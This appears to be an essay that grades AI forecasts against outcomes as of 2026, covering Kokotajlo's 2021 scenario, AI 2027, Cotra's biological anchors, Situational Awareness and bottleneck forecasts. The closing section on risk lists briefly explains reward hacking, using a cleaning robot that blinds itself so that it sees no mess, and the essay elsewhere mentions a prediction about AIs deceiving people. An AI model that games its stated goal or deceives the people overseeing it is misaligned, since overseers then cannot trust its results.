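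Spicer took the rubric from Arb Research, a small research firm. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb to study the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. Arb therefore ignored the fiction and collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, which it worked through in about eight weeks with contractors' help. It also offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change.

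These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the first percentage. On the same measure, Asimov scored 48%, Clarke 58% and Heinlein 6% for predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5. Karnofsky judged the record good enough to justify taking long-range forecasts about AI seriously.

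Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded futurists himself, accuses Karnofsky of judging predictions too generously. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, and says that some passages Arb marked as plainly right were not predictions. One was a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport.

But some vague statements do name an issue. One row in Arb's spreadsheet comes from a 1986 book by Clarke, who wrote that since the military was now paying for robots, people should start worrying about "a higher level of values". The grader marked this right, with the note "almost too vague to mean anything". Getting AI systems to act on good values is now a field of research, so Clarke deserves credit in the first column, even though his statement would be useless as a forecast of a date or a quantity. In the same book, he predicted that thousands of programmers would have to retrain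 as computers learned to write programs. Arb gave that prediction a 0 for 2019, but it looks better in 2026.

Luu's results show that accuracy and issue identification can differ widely. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of people's bad bets. Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders wrote memos in the 1990s with time frames too vague to score, but Luu found the memos uncannily accurate about the relative importance of different technologies. The Microsoft leaders foresaw, for instance, that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. A software company in 1995 would have learned far more from the memos than from a list of safe bets.

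Arb's rubric can't measure this kind of success. It does reward boldness, since a prediction of difficulty 5 with a 40% chance of coming true scores 4 points on average, slightly more than the 3.8 for a piece of expert consensus that is 95% certain. But neither mark depends on how important the subject is, so a bold and correct prediction about a board game scores as much as one about export controls.

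### Thirty-five predictions in an hour

Spicer spent roughly an hour on the grading, or less than two minutes per prediction. He relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search.

| Chapter | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Mean correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

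The bottom row and last column are recalculated because Spicer's totals for the second and third columns are each one too low. A reader noticed the error but proposed a grand total of 37, which is also wrong. Spicer reports a mean correctness of 1.43, but these rows give 1.34. He changed several marks after showing them to another forecaster, Eli Lifland, so the table and the mean may come from different drafts.

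Asimov's mean was 0.82. Spicer calls the comparison with Kokotajlo "somewhat unfair", which understates the problem, since Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo less than three and a half. Even within Kokotajlo's essay, the mean fell by about a third between the chapters on 2022 and 2024.

Spicer was most impressed by the predictions that AI revenue would be high enough in 2023 to pay back training costs within about a year, that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He thought the worst predictions were that excitement would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. He had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society. Wise found much the same in American forecasts from before 1940.

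### The essay in four columns

"The hype is building" and a trade war over chips count equally in these marks. Rereading the essay with the four-column record leads to a different assessment. It helps that Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself when Collier (2026) interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Forecast | Issue named | Direction | Mechanism | Number or date |
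|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Yes | Right | Partly right | Two years late, or not stated |
| Agents built from many model calls | Yes | Right | Mostly right | Right to within a year |
| Chatbots' talk about themselves | Yes | Partly right | Partly right | About right |
| Training on games as the route to agents | False alarm | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Chip shortage eases, then returns | Yes | Wrong for 2024, right for 2026 | Wrong about factories | Wrong for 2024 |
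| AI propaganda and a split internet | False alarm so far | Mostly wrong so far | Wrong | Wrong so far |

Kokotajlo's chapter on 2024 describes a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China, with export controls and tariffs. Collier and others count this forecast as two years late because Washington imposed its main controls in October 2022. But Kokotajlo didn't say when the controls began, only that the battle was under way in 2024, which was correct. He was less accurate about the consequences, since he expected AI to help design chips and keep the controls from slowing progress much. In 2018, the State of AI Report had already predicted a trade war over access to Asian chip firms.

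The essay's most accurate forecast was about agents. Kokotajlo imagined "bureaucracies" in which each call to a model handles part of a task and leaves notes for the next. Told to buy a USB stick, one of them could compare reviews and place the order. By 2025, he wrote, "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", because designers would let them run longer before answering. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and agents that browse the web and write code followed in 2025. The main error is in the chapter on 2024, which predicted that such chains of notes would keep degenerating into gibberish.

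Kokotajlo was right to focus on agents but wrong about how engineers would develop them. In his essay, they train language models on games, starting with the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and the resulting skills carry over to office work. Meta's program Cicero was already playing Diplomacy well in 2022, but its skills did not carry over in this way. Companies instead trained their agents on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business, because processing video is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

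The forecast correctly identified chips as a bottleneck, but it predicted that the shortage would ease in 2024 after companies had built "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Spicer counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, of which only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none the most advanced kind. Collier thinks that none was in production in 2024. Either way, the shortage got worse, and anyone who had relied on the forecast and waited until 2024 to buy chips would have been worse off. The 2026 chapter correctly predicts a new shortage.

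The largest failure is propaganda, which fills much of the chapters on 2024 and 2026. In the scenario, campaigns train models to shift opinions, and the internet divides into four territories run by the Western left, the Western right, China's Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He had extended a trend from 2021, when technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, but the companies then stopped. Later in the interview he added that the effect could be exactly as large as he had predicted without anybody realising it. That may be true, but a forecaster could say the same about any invisible danger, so the fairest grade is "false alarm so far". If each topic's share of the text is a rough measure of how important he expected it to be, this mistake should lower his score more than the one about games.

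The most original forecast concerns what chatbots say about themselves. Kokotajlo wrote that users would ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day, and that companies would train them to give consistent answers. He expected flat denials to give way to more interesting answers because users would find the denials boring. Less than a year later, Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Early chatbots did flatly deny having feelings, and companies have since tried other approaches. Anthropic, for example, does not want its model Claude to insist that it has no feelings. Collier attributed this more to conviction than to sales, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had put too much weight on market forces.

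He also said that he was answering a question nobody had yet asked, and that he thought of it only because he had written the story up to that point. This supports using scenarios to find issues, because a forecaster who has to describe an ordinary day in 2026 comes across things that nobody has yet put on a questionnaire. The evidence is only his recollection, though, and novelists had been writing about machines with feelings for decades. His question about what companies would train their products to say was newer.

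### What the story left out

The essay omits several things that matter a great deal in 2026, including the supply of electricity to data centres, hacking by AI systems, AI help with biological weapons, and original work by AI in mathematics. Programming appears only in passing, when an assistant builds a professor's website, though writing software became one of the first big markets for agents. AI research by AI is limited to chip design and a project to automate the study of models' inner workings.

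Anyone can draw up a list like this after the event, so it would be unfair to turn it into a recall score. A better guide is what Kokotajlo added in *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with Lifland and others in April 2025, less than four years after the first essay. It gives prominence to coding agents, hacking, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Games and propaganda are not prominent in its account of 2025. By his own later judgement, the first essay missed at least three major issues and overrated two.

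### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until superhuman AI arrives during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its first year early in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a speed, where 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario places 13 months after publication would take 20 months.

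The figure depends on how the 15 numerical predictions are combined. Seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, because they consider computing power less central than what AI can do. They made this judgement about which variables matter after the results were in, although it lowered their own score.

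The grades for other items depended on which prediction was used for comparison. The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted in one of the authors' 2025 projections, but at 0.66 times the pace in a graph they had published with an error in it. The item on how much AI speeds up AI research also did badly, partly because a trial by the evaluation group METR had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 tools, and the authors then lowered their estimate of the starting point. AI Futures Project (2026) said in a reply to a reader that the lower estimate had arguably made the grade too harsh.

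*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check after six months, also had trouble with measurement. It mixed up two versions of a test of computer use and had to be corrected. A new record on one version then beat the scenario's forecast for August, but not until October.

The authors also went through their text in words and found most of it on pace. Here are five of their findings in four columns:

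| Forecast for 2025 | Issue named | Direction | Mechanism | Number or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Yes | Right | Right | 74.5% on a standard test by mid-year, not 85% |
| AI speeds up AI research | Yes | Right | Partly right; mostly through coding | Behind pace |
| Help for hackers and makers of bioweapons | Yes | Right | Right | Not stated |
| OpenAI's annual revenue | Yes | Right | Not stated | About $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion |
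| The leading company's head start | Yes | Wrong; the race is closer | Not stated | 0–2 months, not 3–9 |

The last row best shows what an issue score adds. Grading a scenario by a single speed assumes that events are following its route, only more slowly, and doesn't measure a company's lead. A government would care a lot about an error about that lead, because a company could pause for half a year to test a dangerous model and still be in front if it were nine months ahead, but not if it were only a few weeks ahead.

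An issue score would also give little credit for easy items. For example, the scenario has OpenBrain write a document of rules for its model's behaviour, and the graders admit that this was already true when they published. As with the horizon scans, grading only the items in the text can't measure recall.

Later assessments have been small revisions, all about speed rather than whether the scenario picked the right issues. In March 2026 a reader used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to update the estimate to 70%, with a range of 60–80%. The authors moved their forecast dates for advanced AI later during 2025, and AI Futures Project's August 2026 update moved them slightly earlier.

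### How much the graders agree

The evidence on Kokotajlo's two scenarios comes from very few people, and most of them have a connection to him. Lifland, whose comments led Spicer to change some marks in February 2025, published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo five weeks later. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 essay "got it all right", then listed three exceptions. In his own review, Kokotajlo was frank about propaganda and games but more generous to himself in places. He cited his forecast of no self-driving cars to show that he had not overestimated change in the physical world, although Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities by 2024.

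Graders sometimes disagreed about the same item. Spicer counted the forecast that there would be no substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive hits. Collier told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo accepted the correction. Either grader could be right, depending on how much bigger a model must be to count as "substantially" bigger.

How graders combine their marks can matter even more. Volunteers rated 105 of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 12% of their votes were "true". When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only three of the 105 (3%) came out as "true".

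A language model could in theory grade thousands of forecasts by one standard. Spicer tried OpenAI's o3-mini on the chapters for 2022 and 2023, and its correctness marks differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. He called the gap huge. Going by his table, marking every prediction "ambiguous" would have given an average difference of 0.74, and marking every one "right" would have given only 0.47.

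The model also made mistakes in identifying predictions. It merged separate claims and left out the prediction that AIs would not yet deceive people cleverly. It moved a passage about Taiwan from 2024 to 2030, then graded it as though 2030 had already happened. But it also found two predictions that Spicer had missed.

In a separate test, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used OpenAI's models to extract and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same text, depending on the run. In a typical run, a better model matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of those the same grade as Arb. Some of the agreement came from Spicer adjusting his instructions to bring the grades closer to Arb's.

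Those models are now old, and they worked without web search. By August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was using newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of its scoring of ten forecasts. The newer models are surely better at looking up whether something happened. Judging how surprising a forecast was in 2021 is harder for both people and models.

### Knowing how the story ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias. He gave participants a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others were also told that one of the outcomes had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. Those who read only the account gave a British victory about a 34% chance, and those told that the British had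 won gave it about 57%. People told one of the other three outcomes, all false, also rated that outcome as more likely.

Fischhoff then asked new participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they showed much the same bias. In a related study, he and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

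Hindsight bias can affect a grader using Arb's rubric in two ways. Outcomes that now seem obvious will get too low a mark for difficulty, and vague sentences will seem to describe what happened and get too high a mark for correctness. The first error lowers the smartness score and the second raises it, but they may not cancel out. Spicer's grading may show the second error. He first supported the forecast of 5 × 10²⁵ operations by citing a model that had used about a fourteenth of that amount, and a reader then pointed him to a model that came much closer.

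Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that telling graders to ignore how things turned out will not work, so the procedure has to keep that knowledge from them. One person can judge correctness from the evidence, while another judges difficulty using only documents from before August 2021. Neither should know who made the forecast. An organiser can also mix in failed and invented forecasts to see whether the graders can tell them apart. It is difficult to hide who wrote a famous essay, because anyone in the field will recognise the word "bureaucracies". Rewriting the sentences in neutral language hides the author but can make a vague claim look precise.

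Graders can at least state in advance what evidence would reverse their verdicts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another well-known AI essay, does this for each of its verdicts.

A stronger remedy for the difficulty mark is to count how many contemporaries named the same issue. Kokotajlo's challenge to his critics suggests the right comparison, and other people at the same workshop would be a good place to start. Some of his forecasts had obvious sources. He took his figures for the falling cost of computing largely from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them. The day after posting the essay, he added that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users. His forecast about what chatbots would say about themselves has no such obvious source, which is a good reason to value it more highly.

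A newer idea is to ask a language model whose training data stops before the forecast. A model trained only on text from before August 2021 could say how likely each development seemed, or list the issues it expected to matter by 2026, without having lived through the chatbot boom. An organiser could run it a thousand times and count how often it named export controls. (O3-mini would not do for the essay, since its training data ran to October 2023.)

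The difficulty is that later knowledge can leak into the model or the question. Web pages keep their old dates after somebody edits them, so a collection labelled 2021 can contain sentences from 2024. Companies often train a model further after its main data ends, using examples written by people who know what happened next. If the model can search the web, a date filter will let some newer pages through. The wording of a question can also leak information. From a question about whether Washington will restrict chip exports, the model can infer that somebody found the possibility worth asking about. Open questions, such as what will hold AI back, avoid this problem.

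An organiser can test for other leaks of later information by asking about events after the cutoff that nobody could have foreseen, such as the winners of obscure elections or the names of products that had not yet been announced. A model that gets these right more often than chance has seen information from after the cutoff, so its list of issues is no better protected from hindsight than a human panel's.

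## Forecasts of what would limit AI progress

Some AI forecasts are models in which the forecaster names the inputs that progress depends on and gives each one a value. A grader can then judge the choice of inputs separately from their values.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known of these models. She posted it online as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that many of the values could still change because she had worked mainly on its structure. She asked when a company could first afford enough computing to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

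Epoch AI's guide to the model breaks it into four terms. The forecast date is the first year in which

money spent on one training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ operations needed with 2020 methods

Operations are the individual calculations a computer does during training. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in 2020 and reaches 2 when better methods get the same result with half the operations.

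Cotra estimated the term on the right in six ways, using the human brain and its history as a guide. One estimate starts from the operations a brain performs between birth and age 32, and comes to about 10²⁸. Another adds up the operations of all animals with neurons over the course of evolution, and comes to about 10⁴¹. She gave 65% of the weight to three estimates between 10³² and 10³⁷, which assume a network with the brain's processing power. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped.

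For the terms on the left, she assumed the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three. She also assumed spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. The model gave a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by about 2050.

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and found her values for price and spending close to what happened. She had left out the length of training runs, which companies have been extending. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year; later estimates put it at roughly 200%. Epoch AI likewise finds that better methods and data cut the cost of developing a model by a factor of three each year. Computing power adjusted for better methods grew 10.7-fold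 a year, while her values implied 3.6-fold.

### One wrong value and one missing input

Alexander says that training compute in the model had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from the 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, that means reaching about 10³⁵. A simplified version of the model shows how each error changed the forecast date. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year until 2025 and then 2.4-fold a year, as Cotra's slower spending growth after 2025 implies, it reaches the threshold in 2049, close to her own result. The table changes one assumption at a time, using Epoch AI's figure of 20% a year for growth in the length of training runs.

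| Change to the model | Year reached | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2049 | – |
| Add the missing input, run length | 2044 | 5 |
| Let spending grow after 2025 as fast as before | 2042 | 7 |
| Raise algorithmic progress from 30% to 200% a year | 2035 | 14 |
| All three | 2032 | 17 |

Leaving out an input has the same effect as assuming it never changes. Cotra left out the growing length of training runs, which caused an error of only five years because runs lengthened slowly. She included algorithmic progress but gave it the wrong value, which caused an error of 14 years. Leaving it out altogether would have moved the date to 2061, so including it even with a poor value brought the forecast 12 years closer to the corrected one.

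Alexander's praise for the spending forecast needs qualifying, as the third row shows. Cotra expected spending growth to slow after 2025, but the companies' building plans since then show no sign of a slowdown.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input she had spent the least time on. Her main source found that the number of operations needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved every 16 months, or 68% progress a year. She assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at an image test but not at anything as vague as a transformative model. Using the measured 68% would have given 2042, so about half of the 14-year error came from her adjustment. The rest came from the source, since later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

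A blogger known as Nostalgebraist complained at the time that Cotra's elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for its core inputs. Both criticisms suggest that any forecast of this kind should include a ranking of its inputs by how much a plausible error in each would change the answer. Algorithmic progress would have been near the top of Cotra's ranking, and she might then have spent more time on it.

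In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the answers of about 30 superforecasters from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. The median date moved to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. They forecast that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, a figure companies had passed by 2023. Their forecasts of algorithmic progress were closer to the truth than Cotra's. The tournament's questions didn't match her inputs exactly, but the comparison suggests that a good record on numerical questions does not guarantee good values for a model like this.

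Kokotajlo recalled replacing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the method can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, the forecaster's intuition must come first. This is a fair objection to using the model to predict dates. It matters less for identifying the right variables, because the model focused on computing power, spending and algorithms, which did drive progress.

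Nobody can grade the date itself yet. When Alexander calls it about twenty years too late, he is comparing it with current opinion, which could also be wrong.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and named three drivers: more computing, better algorithms and "unhobbling". Unhobbling means getting more out of a trained model, such as by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. He expected each driver to add about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly three.

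Cotra's model has no term for unhobbling. Aschenbrenner named it three months before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, and such models have been central to progress since. His estimate of its effect is almost untestable, though, because there is no agreed way to convert better reasoning into an equivalent amount of computing power. Reasonable estimates of the gain in the essay's first year range from 0.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude.

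In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner thought electricity would probably be the biggest constraint on supply and chips a smaller one. Within chip production, he expected shortages of fast memory and of advanced packaging, the step that connects chips to their memory. In other chapters, he argued that open models would fall behind and that American companies had to protect their secrets from China.

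| Forecast of June 2024 | Issue named | Direction | Mechanism | Number or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity is the main constraint | Yes | Right, though some now rank chips first | Partly right | Unclear |
| Memory and packaging limit chip supply | Yes | Right | Right | Not stated |
| AI investment doubles each year | Yes | Right | Right | On schedule or ahead |
| A big company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Yes | Right | Right | Late |
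| Open models fade | Yes | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | Not stated |
| China copies American advances unless companies improve security | Yes | Right | Partly right; much of the copying seems to use models' public answers | Not stated |

By June 2025, four technology companies had announced about $320 billion of investment for the year, some of it not for AI, compared with roughly $300 billion on Aschenbrenner's schedule. The largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while his trend implied about 300,000. If all the power that companies had contracted for is counted, AI would account for 2.3–2.9% of American electricity demand, close to the 3% his trend implied, but much of that capacity did not exist yet.

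Two people who graded the essay in 2026, both with a lot of help from AI systems, disagreed about its clearest miss. One chose revenue, because the highest estimate for March 2026 was $60 billion a year. But Aschenbrenner forecast $100 billion for the middle of the year, and he called the extrapolation behind it naive. How far the forecast missed depends on whose revenue counts. At his assumed rate of doubling every six months, $60 billion would have grown to about $85 billion by then, a month or two behind his forecast. OpenAI alone was earning about $25 billion a year that spring, which would put it nine months behind.

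The other grader chose open models, which is the better choice. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Chinese models free for anyone to download, such as DeepSeek R1, came close to matching American models released only months earlier. Aschenbrenner's policy advice assumed that secrecy could give the United States a lasting lead. The best models are still closed, which counts in his favor, but a lead of a few months is much less useful for his policy than a lasting one. It is too early to grade his forecast that the American government would start its own AI project by 2027 or 2028.

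### Training data

The supply of human-written text for training language models is limited. In 2022 a group at Epoch AI predicted that AI companies would have used all the high-quality text by 2024. In 2024 the group moved that date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2026 and 2032 (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*).

Two findings had changed their estimate. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the supply by five. Developers could also train a model on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the supply again by two to five. The estimate rose from about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 300 trillion. This increase moved the date by only four years because the amount of text used in training was growing so fast.

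The date also depends on how companies train their models. Training on more text than is strictly efficient produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that doing this moderately would use up the supply of text by 2027, and doing it to an extreme would use it up by 2025.

In a footnote, the group gave graders a way to test whether data had become the bottleneck. AI companies were spending far more on computing than on data, and the group expected that to reverse if data became the main constraint. It has not reversed, and single data centres now cost tens of billions of dollars. Data therefore gets a "yes" for the issue, but it has not been the main limit so far. The group had also noted that text written by AI models reliably improved training only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Companies then trained their reasoning models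 in those fields, so the data shortage may have influenced the direction of research without slowing it.

### Electricity and chips

In 2024 Epoch AI also estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity, using data centres across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
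| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as signals pass through the chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

If training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, the largest in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that this was feasible, and that electricity would probably run short first and chips second. That order is not very certain, because the estimated range for electricity covers a factor of 100, or more than three years of growth, and most of it overlaps with the range for chips.

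Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both named electric power as a bottleneck, within months of each other, but they disagreed widely about how much AI would need. Situational Awareness gives 100 gigawatts for the largest cluster in 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production. Epoch AI gives 6 gigawatts for a training run of about the same size. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double the saving, and that training runs would last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. Aschenbrenner allowed for almost none of this. Run length, the input missing from Cotra's model, therefore accounts for a factor of three. A power company could have learned from either forecast that AI would need a lot of electricity, but not whether to plan for two large power stations or several dozen.

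Elon Musk warned about electricity before either of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, quotes his prediction at a conference in early 2024 that within a year companies would be unable to find enough electricity to run all their chips. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. This is about the best evidence a grader could get, since chips in storage show that more chips would not have helped, but it comes from one company at one time.

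Experts still disagree about which shortage matters most. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power the binding constraint on AI progress. Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of SemiAnalysis thought companies could find ways around the shortage of power. He compared the bottleneck to a game of whack-a-mole and thought it might be moving back to chip manufacturing. He also expected memory to take 30% of the large technology companies' capital spending that year.

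If this account is right, Aschenbrenner's ranking of power above chips was correct for about two years, and his narrower forecast about memory has stayed correct for longer. Kokotajlo's forecast of a new chip shortage in 2026 would also look better.

### Slow adoption and local opposition

A shortage of electricity or chips limits how fast AI improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more concerned with how fast it spreads. They argue that AI will change the economy only as quickly as people and institutions change the way they work, which could take decades, as it did when factories switched from steam to electricity. They cite an estimate that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that only 0.5–3.5% of working hours involved it. The economic historian Paul David had compared computers to electric motors in 1990, so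 the issue was not new.

Revenue is a rough measure of adoption, and it doesn't yet show much delay. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $2 billion in February 2024 to $10 billion in June 2025, doubling about every seven months, where Aschenbrenner had assumed six. But sales can grow very fast while most offices work as they did before, and two years of data can't refute a forecast about decades. Graders could agree now on a better measure, such as the share of working hours that involve AI, and on the level it would have to reach by 2030 for the slow-adoption forecast to count as wrong.

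Slow adoption and a shortage of power can both be limits at the same time, so a grader should ask each forecaster what their bottleneck is supposed to hold back. Someone who expects fast progress in the laboratory and slow change in the economy has made two forecasts, and may be right about both.

Neither Cotra's terms nor Epoch AI's four constraints include opposition from people who live near data centres. Aschenbrenner came closer when he called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made" and blamed permits, utility regulation, environmental reviews and the companies' own climate pledges. He did not single out neighbours or household electricity bills. By March 2025, Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, had counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates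 of both parties campaigned on utility bills blamed on data centres.

On the three-level scale used for EMBERS, Aschenbrenner is right at the broad level, permission to build, but misses the more specific one. When he wrote, residents of Prince William County in Virginia had already been fighting an enormous data-centre project for years. A panel that included a local reporter or a county planner would probably have listed such opposition.

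### AI's help with AI research

The number of skilled researchers also limits AI progress, and AI can loosen that limit by doing some of their work. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. Cotra's model did not include this effect. Tom Davidson added it in an updated version in 2023, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

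The omission did little harm for the first few years. Looking back in early 2026, Alexander wrote that AI improving itself had barely begun to have an effect, and he did not count it among the reasons for Cotra's error. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. The estimate covers one company, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

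A grader assessing Cotra's choice of inputs in 2025 would have called this omission minor, but by the end of 2026 it looks serious. Missing inputs are especially hard to grade early because an input can have no visible effect for years and then become one of the most important. Davidson's version deserves extra credit for adding this input while it still seemed unimportant.

### Bottlenecks that attract money

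When people expect a shortage, prices rise and investors pay for new supply, which can end the shortage before it limits progress. Villalobos and colleagues included this in their forecast, expecting that scarce data would draw money into alternatives and that those alternatives would work. Warnings that people heed pose a similar problem, but here nobody has to believe the forecaster, because a company short of memory will pay more for it whether or not it has read a forecast.

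Money removes some bottlenecks much faster than others. Aschenbrenner noted that the chipmaker TSMC was rapidly adding packaging capacity, and that a gas power station takes about two years to build, while a nuclear one takes a decade. Epoch AI expected the power equipment for a training run in 2030 to cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company with idle chips has good reason to pay a high price for power. Money helps less when a county board refuses a permit or a hospital needs five years to change its procedures. All else being equal, a forecast is more likely to look right ten years later if it names a limit that money does little to remove.

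This would be unfair to someone who correctly predicted a shortage that investors then fixed. A grader can allow for this by counting a bottleneck as real if companies waited because of it or spent heavily to remove it. Memory would pass this test if it took anything like 30% of the large companies' capital spending, even if no project stopped for lack of it. Training text has not passed it so far.

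Forecasts of bottlenecks are also too easy to get right when the bottleneck keeps moving. If packaging, electricity, memory and chip manufacturing each become the main limit at some point in a decade, a forecaster who named any of them in 2024 can eventually claim success. Requiring each forecast to include dates, such as "electricity, from 2025 to 2027", prevents this. Forecasters who expect investment to end the shortage can say so, with an estimate of the time and money required. If the shortage then ends on schedule, the grader can credit them for the mechanism instead of recording a false alarm.

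## Lists of AI risks compared with what happened

Unlike a forecaster, who expects the predicted event to happen, someone who lists AI risks usually hopes to prevent them and seldom gives a probability or a date. Risk lists are therefore easy to write and hard to prove wrong, especially if they are long. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) gathered the risks from earlier frameworks into one database, which held over 1,600 by 2025, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Nearly any accident with AI will match one of them, so a forecast that listed them all would have excellent recall but tell readers very little.

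Four shorter lists, published between 2016 and 2024, make a better test.

### What each list named

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways that AI systems could cause accidents, using an office-cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a harmful side effect). It might turn off its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking, where a system meets its goal as stated but not as intended). The other three problems are judging work that people have no time to inspect properly (scalable oversight), trying out dangerous actions while learning (safe exploration), and carrying habits into a new setting where they do harm (distributional shift). The paper is specific about mechanisms but gives no dates. It mentions privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse, transparency and economic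 policy only briefly, as related topics.

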